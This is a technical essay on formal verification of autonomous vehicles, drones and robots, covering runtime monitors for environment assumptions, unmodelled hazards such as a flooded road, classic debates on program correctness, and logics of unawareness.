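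*Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) describes the same experiment more fully but gives different absolute figures. The table shows both sets of figures, with times in minutes and seconds.

| Environment model | Short account | Fuller account |
|---|---|---|
| All sixteen sets of percepts, written by hand | 949 states, 18:55 | 4,906 states, 32:17 |
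| All sixteen sets, from a trace expression | 949 states, 20:04 | 4,906 states, 30:37 |
| The ten sets that the two rules allow | 355 states, 4:45 | 1,677 states, 8:22 |

The first two rows have the same number of states, which suggests that the software translates trace expressions correctly. The two rules exclude only six of the sixteen sets, but they reduce the number of states by over 60 per cent and the time taken by about three-quarters, because the exclusion applies each time the search branches.

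The original agent has the property in both models, so the assumptions only made its proof faster. They are essential to the proof for the version that lets the driver overrule the agent. This version does not have the property in the unrestricted model, because the car never brakes if the driver keeps accelerating when it is unsafe. In the restricted model the driver never does this, and the proof succeeds.

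Ferrando and colleagues ran this version in a simulated motorway and made the car crash by accelerating it in unsafe conditions. The monitor logged an error when the car accelerated unsafely, recording that event and the events it would have accepted instead.

A short drive illustrates how the monitor arrives at this. The monitor receives an event whenever a percept appears or disappears, and it checks each event against both rules. At the start, `safe` is absent and the driver's feet are off the pedals.

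| Step | Event | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `safe` appears | Accepts it. The driver may now accelerate |
| 2 | `driver_accelerates` appears | Accepts it. `safe` must now stay until the driver lets go, and `driver_brakes` must not appear |
| 3 | `at_speed_limit` appears | Accepts it. Neither rule mentions it |
| 4 | `driver_accelerates` disappears | Accepts it |
| 5 | `safe` disappears | Accepts it. The driver may no longer accelerate |
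| 6 | `driver_accelerates` appears | Rejects it and logs an error |

If steps 4 and 5 are swapped, the car ahead brakes, `safe` disappears, and the driver lifts their foot half a second later. The monitor rejects the disappearance of `safe`, because for half a second the driver is accelerating in unsafe conditions. Any driver's reaction time would produce this alarm. Ferrando and colleagues point out that a broken assumption need not mean danger, and they leave it to later work to distinguish harmless breaches from serious ones.

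By their account, the property fails when the driver *keeps* accelerating, so a weaker assumption might be enough, namely that the driver eventually lets go. But no monitor could refute an "eventually" assumption. The weakest assumption that supports a proof may therefore not be the best one to monitor. "The driver lets go within two seconds" would be a reasonable compromise, if the engineers can redo the proof with it.

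Ferrando and colleagues intend the monitor for use both during testing and after release. During testing, an alarm means that an assumption is unrealistic, and the engineers can revise it and run the proof again. After release, an alarm should pass control to a person or a simpler safe system. The rules in the 2018 version could relate only pairs of percepts, so they could not express, for example, that the car reaches the speed limit only after it has accelerated. Trace expressions are also hard to read. In 2021, Ferrando and colleagues added a simpler language that a program translates into trace expressions, and they applied the method to a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity as well as to the car.

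### Alarms that come too late

In the crash, the monitor reported the breach as soon as it happened, but that may leave no time to respond. Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, studied this problem with a simulated delivery robot that meets a moving obstacle head-on. They used UPPAAL, a model checker for systems in which timing matters, to check that the robot is never moving when it collides. The proof assumes that no obstacle moves faster than 0.2 metres per second. If the monitor detects a faster one within a certain radius, called the reaction area, the robot brakes.

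The robot calculates the distance at which it has to start braking as

*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>*t* + *v*<sub>o</sub>*t* + *buffer*,

where *v*<sub>r</sub> is its own speed, *t* the time it needs to stop, and *v*<sub>o</sub> the greatest speed it assumes for the obstacle. Suppose it travels at 0.5 metres per second and takes 2 seconds to stop. Leaving out the buffer, it needs 1.4 metres for an obstacle moving at 0.2 metres per second but 2.2 metres for one moving at 0.6. With a reaction area of 2 metres, the monitor would correctly report that the second obstacle is too fast, and the robot would still hit it.

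Aniculaesei and colleagues tested many combinations of obstacle speed and reaction area. Some collisions happened because the obstacle was too fast even for a large reaction area. Others happened even though the obstacle kept to the assumed speed, because the reaction area was too small for the robot to stop in. In some combinations, the obstacle broke the speed assumption and the robot still stopped in time. In these tests, the monitor thus kept the robot safe in some situations that the proof doesn't cover.

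One remedy is to predict a breach of an assumption before it occurs. In *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*, Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues did this for a drone that patrols three locations while avoiding no-fly zones. Software had generated the flight plan from a logical specification that did not account for wind. The monitor uses a much more detailed model to simulate the flight ahead from the drone's position, its orientation and the wind, and estimates how far the drone will pass from the centre of the target zone. If that distance is too large, the controller can try again, skip the location or abandon the mission.

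In a simulated flight with steadily rising wind, the predicted error on the drone's second trip from the first location to the second went above 100 metres. The drone replanned until it found a workable path. Later the wind grew too strong, and the controller sent the drone back to its launch point. The plan had no term for wind, but the monitor did. A monitor can therefore use terms that are missing from the plan it protects, but its engineers still have to think of them.

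### Mistaken percepts

The cruise-control monitor receives the same percepts as the agent. If a dirty sensor keeps reporting `safe` when the car ahead is too close, a driver who accelerates violates the intended meaning of the second rule, but the monitor accepts the event. A glitch like the one that reported both pedals pressed can cause the opposite error, a false alarm.

Such errors can be common, and TaxiNet's estimates were worst where the plane was closest to leaving the taxiway. According to the error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues list, the network was right 96 per cent of the time when the plane was in the middle band, within about 2.7 metres of the centre line. When the plane was in the band to the left, the network reported the middle band 68 per cent of the time.

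The taxiway monitor tolerates these errors because it uses the estimate only to work out the controller's next command, never as the plane's actual position. But this makes it depend entirely on the model of how the plane responds, so a crosswind can make it fail. A monitor for the cruise-control car could not use this approach so easily, because the rule it checks is about whether `safe` holds.

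Another approach is to check a percept against other measurements. Gorostiaga and colleagues call it a "silent mission failure" when the assumptions fail and the goal is not achieved, but the user believes that it was. In their search-and-rescue mission, the drone photographs zones one by one, and the plan counts a zone as searched when the camera reports a picture. If the drone was tilted at that moment, the picture may show only part of the zone and miss the person in it.

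The monitor therefore checks that, at every moment between the command to take a picture and the camera's reply, the drone is within 1 metre of its target point and tilted by no more than about 3 degrees. It smooths the position readings first because they are noisy. Smoothing reduces false alarms but makes a monitor slower to react to a real change. This delay mattered little on this mission because the monitor only kept a record for people to study afterwards.

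### Combining uncertain monitors

A proof usually rests on several assumptions, and for many of them a monitor can give only a probability that they hold. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) study how to combine these probabilities into one figure for the whole guarantee.

Each of their monitors outputs a confidence *M* between 0 and 1 that its assumption *A* holds. The monitor is well calibrated if, among all the times it outputs 0.8, the assumption holds in about 80 per cent. They measure the average departure from this as

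ECE = E | Pr(*A* | *M*) − *M* |,

the expected calibration error. If a proof needs two assumptions, the simplest combined confidence is the product *M*<sub>1</sub>*M*<sub>2</sub>. Let *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> be the largest calibration errors of the two monitors. Then Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the expected error of the product is at most

max(4*e*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub>, √(Var *M*<sub>1</sub> · Var *M*<sub>2</sub>) + *e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub> + *e*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub>).

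For two monitors with errors of up to 0.05 and variances of 0.04, this comes to about 0.14, so the combined figure can be noticeably worse than either monitor's, even when both monitors are good.

The bound also has conditions, most importantly that the two assumptions are independent given the combined confidence. Suppose each assumption holds with probability 0.9. If the proof needs both, independence gives 0.81. The true figure must lie between 0.8 and 0.9, so independence overstates the probability by at most 0.01. But a proof may need only one of them, such as when at least one of two cameras must work. Independence then gives 0.99. If fog blinds both cameras whenever it blinds either, the true figure is 0.9, and the chance of losing both is ten times the monitor's estimate. Ruchkin and colleagues warn about assumptions that share a cause of failure, and engineers often add a second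 sensor so that the system can rely on either one.

The method was tested on two simulated systems. One is a car with a weak engine that has to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. The other is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from it. In both, one assumption is about the system's state, such as where it starts, and the other is that its recent motion fits the model. In a third of the underwater runs, a fin could jam, which limits how sharply the vehicle can turn. The monitor for the second assumption has no term for a fin, but it can detect a jam that makes the motion depart from the model.

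The table shows how well each confidence separated safe runs from unsafe ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Confidence used | Car on a hill | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State assumption only | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Motion assumption only | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The product did better than either monitor alone, though on the underwater vehicle it was only slightly better than the first. These results depend on how closely violations of the assumptions correspond to real danger. When an assumption failed, the car succeeded in only 18 per cent of cases and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in only 6 per cent. For an assumption that drivers often break without harm, such as the rule about the two pedals, low confidence would be a much weaker sign of danger.

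In a safety-critical system, too much confidence is worse than too little, so Ruchkin and colleagues also adjusted the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. On the underwater vehicle, the product then no longer overstated the chance of safety. On the car, the adjustment made almost no difference, and the worst overstatement stayed at about 18 percentage points. The car's motion monitor had become more cautious on average but less cautious when it was at least 90 per cent confident, which is when an operator would be most inclined to trust it. They suggest using this kind of confidence estimate as an early warning, not as the final judgement of whether the system is safe.

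## What a proof leaves out when the model has no term for something

A monitor computes its verdict or probability from the events it receives. If two situations produce the same events, the monitor must produce the same output for both, even if one is dangerous. No monitor over the cruise-control agent's four percepts can therefore detect the flood.

### Two drives with the same percepts

The argument has four steps.

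1. The truth of a formula depends only on the terms in it. Logicians define truth from the bottom up, as Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, do. Each state fixes which basic statements are true, such as `safe`. "Not φ" is true when φ is false, and "φ and ψ" is true when both are. Two states that agree on the basic statements therefore agree on every formula built from them in this way.
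2. The words "always" and "eventually" only refer to other moments in the same run. Two runs that agree on the basic statements at every moment therefore agree on every formula about time as well.
3. Let *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> be two histories of the world, *P*(*w*) the sequence of percepts that a history produces, and *m* a monitor. If *P*(*w*<sub>1</sub>) = *P*(*w*<sub>2</sub>), then *m*(*P*(*w*<sub>1</sub>)) = *m*(*P*(*w*<sub>2</sub>)).
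4. If *w*<sub>1</sub> is safe and *w*<sub>2</sub> is not, *m* cannot be right about both.

Step 3 holds for any program in place of *m*, including a neural network or the agent itself. An agent that receives the same percepts makes the same choices, or makes them with the same probabilities if it chooses at random.

The flooded road shows how differently two such histories can end. Suppose the cruise-control car is approaching a stationary car on a road with a speed limit of 30 metres per second. Its formula assumes a braking rate of 6 metres per second squared and, to keep the numbers simple, adds a fixed 5 metres for reaction time, so the agent receives `safe` when the gap exceeds 30²/(2 × 6) + 5 = 80 metres. On the flooded road, the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared.

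| Moment | Percepts on both roads | Dry road | Flooded road |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is below the speed limit | `safe` | It accelerates | It accelerates |
| It reaches 30 metres per second | `safe`, `at_speed_limit` | It holds its speed | It holds its speed |
| The gap shrinks to 80 metres | `at_speed_limit` | It starts to brake | It starts to brake |
| Its speed falls below the limit | None | It slows at the assumed rate | It slows at half that rate |
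| The drive ends | None | It stops 5 metres short | It hits the stationary car at about 20 metres per second |

The car receives the same percepts on both roads, but the outcomes differ. Nobody touches a pedal, so neither rule about the driver is broken. The property that Ferrando and colleagues proved also holds on both roads. It requires that the car always eventually either believes it is safe or is braking, and on the flooded road the car is braking when it crashes.

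An extra input can help the monitor distinguish the two histories. If it also received the car's speed, it would detect after one second of braking that the car was travelling at 27 metres per second instead of the expected 24. But by then the stationary car would be about 50 metres away, and the flooded car would need about 120 metres to stop. A sensor that measured tyre grip before the car braked would be more useful.

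In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) call for methods to detect when an agent's model no longer matches its surroundings. They point out that neither runtime monitors nor out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike a system's training data, are designed for this. If a novel situation produces the same percepts as a familiar one, even a better-designed detector would need another input to tell them apart.

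An unnamed thing does not always cause harm or need a name of its own. A coarse term such as "solid object ahead" covers a fallen piano. With a low enough assumed braking rate, the car would stop in time on both roads without distinguishing them.

### The objection that the flood breaks an assumption

One might reply that the flood does break the assumption that the agent receives `safe` only when accelerating really is safe. If engineers state this assumption, the flood contradicts it, and out-of-vocabulary novelty no longer looks like a separate kind of novelty.

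John McCarthy (1989) supports this view in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* by distinguishing two kinds of specification, with names borrowed from the philosophy of language. An *illocutionary* specification relates a program's inputs to its outputs, while a *perlocutionary* one states what the program should bring about in the world. His example is a program that tells pilots when to land. Whether it gives the right instructions for its inputs is a purely mathematical question. Whether the planes land safely also depends on the sensors, the radio, whether the pilots obey, what condition the planes are in, and whether other planes are flying outside the system. With a mathematical theory of all these, one could prove the perlocutionary specification too.

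Much of the objection is correct. By Li and colleagues' rule, if the result about the model is true but the guarantee about the world fails, one of the assumptions linking the two must be false. On the flooded road, the car needs 155 metres to stop with 5 metres to spare, but it receives `safe` until the gap is 80 metres. The assumption about `safe` is therefore false for the last 75 metres before the car brakes, or two and a half seconds.

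This covers only harm that the guarantee rules out. If the water swept the car sideways into a ditch, the guarantee about the car ahead and all the assumptions it depends on might still hold. So harmful out-of-vocabulary novelty usually, but not always, makes some linking assumption false.

The objection also fails to give the monitor anything to check. In symbols, the assumption is

□(`safe` → accelerating is safe).

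The monitor receives only the percept. If it uses the percept on both sides of the implication, the assumption becomes □(`safe` → `safe`), which is true on every road. The monitor could not detect a violation even over an endless run, although it could for an "eventually" assumption.

Engineers can give a monitor independent evidence about a percept. Gorostiaga and colleagues did this by checking a drone's photographs against its position and tilt, but they first had to guess what might make the photographs misleading. The assumption that `safe` is correct doesn't help engineers make that guess, because ice, a trailer, a dirty sensor and a flood would all make it false. An investigator can therefore explain the crash by saying that an assumption failed, but an engineer choosing sensors needs to know that the model has no term for water.

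### Smith on models and the world

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made the general point in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium that year on accidental nuclear war. The paper begins with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles. Its radar had picked up the rising moon, which the designers had not allowed for. The people who assessed the threat doubted the report because the system was new, international tension was fairly low and the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York.

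Unlike the flood, the moon showed up on the radar, but the system labeled it with a term it already had, "missile". A real attack that produced the same radar signals would have led to the same report. People could tell the difference only because they had information that the radar did not provide.

Smith draws the computer, the model and the world as three boxes in a row. Model theory, a branch of mathematical logic, studies how a program or a formula relates to the model. Smith argues that there is no comparable theory of how the model relates to the world. A specification and a program are both written in the model's terms, so a proof of correctness shows only that two formal descriptions are compatible. Smith would replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". He sees no reason to think that proving the 1960 system correct would have revealed the problem with the moon.

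Simulation has the same limitation because a simulator is also based on a model. If that model has no term for water, the simulated roads are always dry.

Smith's examples from traffic lights illustrate both kinds of novelty. He once saw a tractor only halfway across a junction when the lights changed for the cross traffic. The designers had assumed a shorter crossing time, an assumption one can state and measure. Bicycles are an example of the other kind. The lights respond to metal detectors under the road, and a bicycle often contains too little iron to trigger them, so the controller receives the same input as when the road is empty.

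Smith also believes that some assumptions behind a specification are "unstatable". His example is a contract for a refrigerator, which would specify the temperature and the price but probably not that the refrigerator mustn't fling projectiles when someone opens the door. Anyone who thinks of that requirement can easily state it, as Smith does here, but nobody can show that the list of such requirements is complete.

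### Fetzer and the replies from verification researchers

A better-known objection to verification concerns the computer more than its surroundings. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, argues that deduction can verify an algorithm, because an algorithm is a logical structure, but not a program, because a program has physical effects when a machine runs it. Fetzer concludes that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

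Ten researchers replied in an angry letter to the journal (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989, *Editorial Process Verification*). They called Fetzer's target a straw man because he cited nobody who claimed that verification gives an absolute guarantee about a program running on hardware. They added that many technical papers he had not cited carefully set out the limits of proofs. Fetzer answered that he was attacking the position of Tony Hoare, a founder of the field. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but is not conclusive.

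The logician Jon Barwise tried to settle the dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He accuses both sides of confusing a mathematical model with the thing it represents, which he calls the Fallacy of Identification. He considers program verification a branch of applied mathematics, with the same uncertainty about its models as any other branch. Models of computers are good by that standard, but models of their surroundings and users are much worse, and Barwise attributes many "bugs" in released software to situations that nobody anticipated. He therefore separates *program correctness* from *computer system correctness*, which also requires a reliable model of the environment.

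A dispute over a quotation shows how easily the environment gets left out. Hoare wrote that one can in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it "in any given environment". Barwise quoted the sentence without those four words, and the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to complain. Barwise replied that restoring the words does not settle the matter, because "environment" can mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

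Later replies are less conciliatory. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, uses a single counterexample to refute the claim that verification is impossible. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program meets it, including one running on real hardware. This counterexample works against a claim about all programs, but such a specification requires nothing of the world, so no novelty could violate it.

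In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) thinks Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether. Paulson, who works on verification, accepts that theorems are about models and that engineers must deal with every simplifying assumption, though not necessarily by proof. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel whose functions are all verified, still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it doesn't cover, the timing, and whether the interface is what they intended.

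Real-world testing can reveal a missing term, but only if the testers happen to meet the right conditions. A test drive through a flood, for example, would have shown the problem with `safe`. Paulson warns that software can fail in ways that ordinary experience gives no hint of, like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

Smith's argument is more useful than Fetzer's for judging a verified agent, because it concerns the relation between the model and the world, which differs between the dry road and the flooded one. Fetzer's argument applies equally to both roads, since a physical computer runs the program on each.

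### The logic of unawareness

Economists met a similar problem when they tried to model people who sign contracts without foreseeing everything that could happen. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of someone who has a house built and never considers that city regulations might forbid the planned driveway. This person does not know about the regulations and does not know that they do not know.

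The usual model has a set Ω of possible states, and an event is a set of states. *K*(*E*) is the set of states in which the agent knows that *E* has occurred, *U*(*E*) is the set in which it is unaware of *E*, and ¬ means "all the other states". Dekel and colleagues propose three axioms. If *E* is "the road is flooded", they are:

- **Plausibility:** *U*(*E*) ⊆ ¬*K*(*E*) ∩ ¬*K*¬*K*(*E*). An agent unaware of the flood does not know that the road is flooded, and does not know that it does not know.
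- **KU introspection:** *K*(*U*(*E*)) = ∅. The agent never knows that the flood is the thing it is unaware of.
- **AU introspection:** *U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)). An agent unaware of the flood is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Standard models usually also assume *necessitation*, *K*(Ω) = Ω, which means that the agent always knows whatever is true in every state. Together these rule out unawareness:

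1. Suppose the agent is unaware of *E*. By AU introspection, it is unaware of *U*(*E*).
2. By plausibility, applied to *U*(*E*), it does not know that it does not know *U*(*E*).
3. By KU introspection, it does not know *U*(*E*) in any state, so "it does not know *U*(*E*)" is true in every state.
4. The agent therefore fails to know something that is true in every state, which contradicts necessitation.

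In symbols, *U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)) ⊆ ¬*K*¬*K*(*U*(*E*)) = ¬*K*(Ω) = ∅. Dekel and colleagues also replace necessitation with *monotonicity*, the rule that if *E* implies *F*, an agent that knows *E* knows *F*. Then an agent unaware of even one event knows nothing.

They trace the difficulty to using the same states for both the analyst's description of the world and the agent's. If an analyst includes water in the states, the model treats the agent as if it could distinguish wet states from dry ones. They suggest adding states that represent the agent's view, in which "the road is flooded" is neither true nor false.

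Some later authors dispute the result. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that an unaware agent's knowledge violates necessitation anyway, and that a revised version of the rule leaves room for unawareness. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object that the proof needs the three axioms to hold in every state, including states that only represent what the agent considers possible. They construct a standard three-state model where the axioms hold in the state that represents the real situation, and the agent in that state is unaware of something.

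But Fritz and Lederman also derive the same problem in another way. Suppose that an agent aware of "not *p*" is aware of *p*, and one aware of "*p* and *q*" is aware of each. In a standard model, *E* is the same set as *E* ∩ Ω, so an agent aware of *E* is aware of Ω, and hence of its complement, ∅. Since ∅ is the same set as ∅ ∩ *F*, the agent is aware of *F*, whatever *F* is. They avoid this conclusion by rejecting the assumption about "and" for some meanings of "aware". They distinguish attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it. The cruise-control agent lacks the concept of water, so it could not consider the flood however much attention it paid.

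### What an agent can express about its own vocabulary

Two other approaches change the model. Fagin and Halpern published one of them in 1988, ten years before Dekel and colleagues' result. As Halpern and Rêgo describe it, each state has a list of the formulas the agent is aware of. The agent knows a formula *implicitly* if it is true in every state the agent considers possible, and *explicitly* if it is also on the list. "The road is flooded or it is not" and "`safe` is present or it is not" are both true in every state, but only the second is on the cruise-control agent's list. The model can represent this difference because awareness applies to formulas, not to sets of states.

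*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) uses several state spaces arranged in layers, with a richer vocabulary in the higher ones. For the two drives, a higher space would contain a dry state and a flooded state, both of which would correspond to the same state in the lower space, which has only the four percepts. An agent confined to the lower space considers only its states, none of which is either dry or flooded. The layered structure allows real unawareness while keeping strong properties of knowledge.

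In both approaches, an analyst can state that the agent is unaware of the flood. The agent itself cannot state this if, as is common, it is aware of a formula exactly when it has all of the formula's basic terms. It also cannot state that there is something it is unaware of, because the language cannot refer to an unspecified formula.

People often know this about themselves. Halpern and Rêgo's example is a doctor who refers a patient to a cancer specialist, knowing that the specialist is aware of relevant facts that the doctor isn't, but not which ones. They add the quantifier "there exists" to Fagin and Halpern's language. With *A* for "is aware of" and *X* for "explicitly knows", the agent can then satisfy

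*X*(∃*x* ¬*A* *x*),

meaning that it knows there is a formula it is unaware of. This logic still cannot represent an agent that is unsure whether its vocabulary is complete. The two researchers corrected this in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009). They also showed that, under natural assumptions, the part of the new logic without quantifiers has exactly the same axioms as a logic by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper.

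| Approach | What the agent can express about missing terms |
|---|---|
| Standard state space with the 1998 axioms and necessitation | Nothing, since the agent is never unaware of anything |
| Fagin and Halpern's lists, or layered state spaces | Nothing, though an analyst can express it |
| Lists with "there exists" | "There is something I have no term for" |
| The 2009 logic | "There may be something I have no term for" |

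The last sentence in the table is the right one for almost any agent on a public road, but it cannot serve as an alarm, because the cruise-control agent would have the same reason to assert it on the dry road as on the flooded one. Engineers can still use it when designing the agent, for instance to justify a longer stopping distance at all times. It can also give an agent a reason to explore, as in *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014), where a special "explore" action may reveal actions that the agent did not know it had.

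## Guarantees that do not need to name the object

A proof can cover things that nobody listed if it describes them only by their effects. For example, "solid object ahead" covers a fallen piano. The techniques below are ordered from simplest to most demanding, and each involves a tradeoff.

### Allow every combination of percepts

The environment model that Dennis and colleagues recommend, in which any of the sixteen sets of percepts can arrive at any moment, already works this way. Suppose a deer runs onto the road and `safe` disappears. The model has no term for a deer, but the model checker has tried removing `safe` at every point in every run, so the proof covers whatever the agent does next. It also covers a spider on the sensor that makes `safe` flicker, and any other cause that reaches the agent only through the four percepts.

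Checking every set of percepts takes more computing time as percepts are added, because the number of sets doubles with each one and passes a million at twenty. Some useful properties are also false when the environment is unrestricted, as Ferrando and colleagues found for the agent that lets the driver overrule it. The guarantee covers only the agent's decisions, and these may not suit the situation, since the agent will brake for the spider just as it does for the deer.

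After model checking, Dennis and colleagues add hypotheses about the environment as separate logical statements to reach conclusions about the world. They argue that assumptions inside an executable model may go unnoticed by the people who rely on the result, and even by the modellers. Separate statements are easier to find and revise. If engineers learn more about the environment, they can change a hypothesis and redo the deduction without rerunning the model checker.

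### State the property over whatever the sensors detect

A guarantee about collisions has to refer to the objects a car might hit, but it doesn't have to identify them. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examined reports of fatal crashes involving automated vehicles. In one, the perception system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian, with low confidence each time, and ended up ignoring the pedestrian. In the others, the system failed to detect a truck, a white trailer and a crash barrier.

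They argue that avoiding a collision does not require classification at all. Let *O*<sub>1</sub>, …, *O*<sub>M</sub> be the areas that the obstacles occupy and *x* the position of the car. Then

*x* is outside *O*<sub>1</sub>, and outside *O*<sub>2</sub>, …, and outside *O*<sub>M</sub>

is equivalent to

*x* is outside *O*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *O*<sub>2</sub> ∪ … ∪ *O*<sub>M</sub>.

The car therefore needs only the combined area of the obstacles, not where one ends and the next begins. It also doesn't need to detect a vehicle completely hidden behind a wall, because avoiding the wall also avoids the vehicle. It does need accurate distances. Underestimating the distance to an obstacle only makes the car more cautious, but overestimating it can cause a crash, so the proof needs an upper limit on the overestimate.

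Bansal and colleagues then analysed an existing program that separates obstacles from the ground using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser beams. Their guarantee gives a minimum height for each distance. In their simplified version, the program always detects an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *ax* + *b*,

where *a* and *b* depend on the sensor. Suppose *a* is 0.002 and *b* is 0.02 metres. The program then detects anything at least 10 centimetres tall by the time it is 40 metres away. With the cruise-control car's formula for a dry road, which requires *v*²/12 + 5 metres, a car that has to stop within 40 metres can travel at up to about 20 metres per second. At 30 metres per second it needs 80 metres, and at that distance the guarantee covers only obstacles at least 18 centimetres tall.

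The guarantee applies to a piano, a sofa or a type of vehicle that does not exist yet, but its conditions exclude some objects. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023), which adapts the analysis to air taxis, requires obstacles to have surfaces too large to fit between neighbouring laser beams. A hanging cable might not meet this condition. *Perception Simplex* (2022) analyses only the step that separates obstacles from the ground, so its guarantee does not prevent the later features that reduce false alarms from discarding a real obstacle.

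### Introspective environment modelling

Seshia turns this idea into a general method called introspective environment modelling. Engineers usually describe an environment first and then check whether the system is safe in it. Seshia instead proposes analysing the system and its sensors to work out which environments the system is safe in.

The method uses four groups of variables:

- *x*<sub>S</sub> is the state of the system, such as the car's own position and speed.
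- *x*<sub>E</sub> is the state of the environment. The engineers do not know its value or even which variables it contains.
- *y* is what the sensors report.
- *z* is what the system tells its actuators, such as the brakes, to do.

The specification that the engineers really want, Φ\*, is about *x*<sub>S</sub> and *x*<sub>E</sub>. For a self-driving car it might be

□(the distance to *o* is greater than 0, for every object *o* on the road).

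The car cannot check this while driving, because nobody knows the full list of objects. Seshia therefore substitutes a specification Φ that uses only *x*<sub>S</sub>, *y* and *z*:

for the next τ seconds, the distance to *o* is greater than 0, for every object *o* that the sensors detect.

The time limit is there because sensors can observe the surroundings accurately enough only for a short period.

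The substitute is useful only if it implies the real specification. Seshia links the two through a sensor model Σ, which, when *x*<sub>E</sub> is unknown, is the set of all sequences of readings that the sensors could physically produce in some environment. An environment is consistent with Σ if it produces only sequences in that set. The link is then Seshia's Proposition 1:

For every environment consistent with Σ, if the system satisfies Φ, it also satisfies Φ\*.

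This proposition is a requirement that engineers have to establish for their own sensors, not a theorem that Seshia proves for all of them. Suppose the LiDAR cannot detect an object on the road. The readings are the same as on an empty road, so they belong to Σ. The car then hits the object while satisfying Φ, because it has kept its distance from everything it detected, and the proposition is false. So besides knowing which readings are possible, engineers need a premise that the car will detect everything it could hit. In Seshia's example, the premise is that the LiDAR covers the whole scene and makes no errors.

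The remaining task is to find an assumption Ψ, also written in *x*<sub>S</sub>, *y* and *z*, such that the system satisfies Ψ → Φ in every environment consistent with Σ. Ideally Ψ is the weakest such assumption. Seshia makes two further demands:

1. **Ψ must be cheap to monitor.** The time and memory needed to check it must grow more slowly than the length of the run, and ideally not at all.
2. **Ψ must fail early.** If Φ is going to fail, Ψ must fail well before it, so that the system has time to respond.

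When Ψ fails, the system should detect the failure and switch to behaviour that preserves some more basic safety property.

Seshia admits that noise makes realistic sensor models difficult to build, but expects them to be easier to build than environment models because there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments. That is a good reason to prefer the method, though the number of sensor types is a poor guide to how many strange ways one sensor can fail.

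### Five cars in the next lane

Seshia's example is the self-driving car that passes five slower cars, A to E, any of which might pull out. It travels at 20 metres per second, needs 40 metres to stop, and brakes if something moves into its path. Cars C, D and E are more than 40 metres ahead, so it can stop before reaching them however suddenly they pull out. For A and B, Seshia gives this assumption about their sideways speeds, in metres per second:

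*v*<sub>A</sub> < 1 and *v*<sub>B</sub> < 0.5.

The car checks it every few milliseconds. Seshia doesn't state how far ahead A and B are, but the limits fit distances of 20 and 40 metres:

1. Lanes are 3 metres wide and cars at most 2 metres wide, so a car in the middle of its lane has 0.5 metres free on each side.
2. The sideways gap between two cars in neighbouring lanes is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 metre.
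3. At 20 metres per second, the self-driving car reaches A in 1 second. To get in the way by then, A must move sideways at 1 metre per second.
4. It reaches B in 2 seconds, so B needs only 0.5 metres per second.

Seshia assumes the car needs 2 seconds to stop, but that is how long it takes to cover 40 metres at 20 metres per second *without* braking. A car that brakes evenly from that speed averages 10 metres per second, so it takes 4 seconds to stop over the same distance. The other cars therefore have longer to drift across, and the limits should be stricter.

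| Car | Distance ahead | Time to reach it at constant speed | Sideways limit | Time to reach it while braking | Sideways limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 m | 1 s | 1 m/s | 1.2 s | 0.85 m/s |
| B | 40 m | 2 s | 0.5 m/s | 4 s | 0.25 m/s |

These figures treat A and B as not moving forwards. If they are, the self-driving car takes longer to catch up with them, which also gives them more time to drift. An assessor can find such problems because the assumption consists of two numbers about quantities the car measures.

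The assumption is very easy to monitor, but it doesn't always fail early enough for the car to stop in time. If A is moving slowly 20 metres ahead and suddenly swerves at 3 metres per second, the monitor detects the breach at once, but the car needs 40 metres to stop.

Seshia derived these limits by hand and describes the process as tedious. For simpler models, a program can find the assumption. In another of Seshia's examples, a car has to keep a leading car in sight on a road divided into numbered squares, while a third car may pull in between them. The program works as follows:

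1. It looks for a controller that meets the specification whatever the other cars do. If there is one, no assumption is necessary.
2. If there is none, it builds a graph of all the ways in which the other cars can force a failure.
3. It cuts the graph at least *T* steps before any failure. Each cut becomes a rule of the form "in situation *a*, *b* must not come next".

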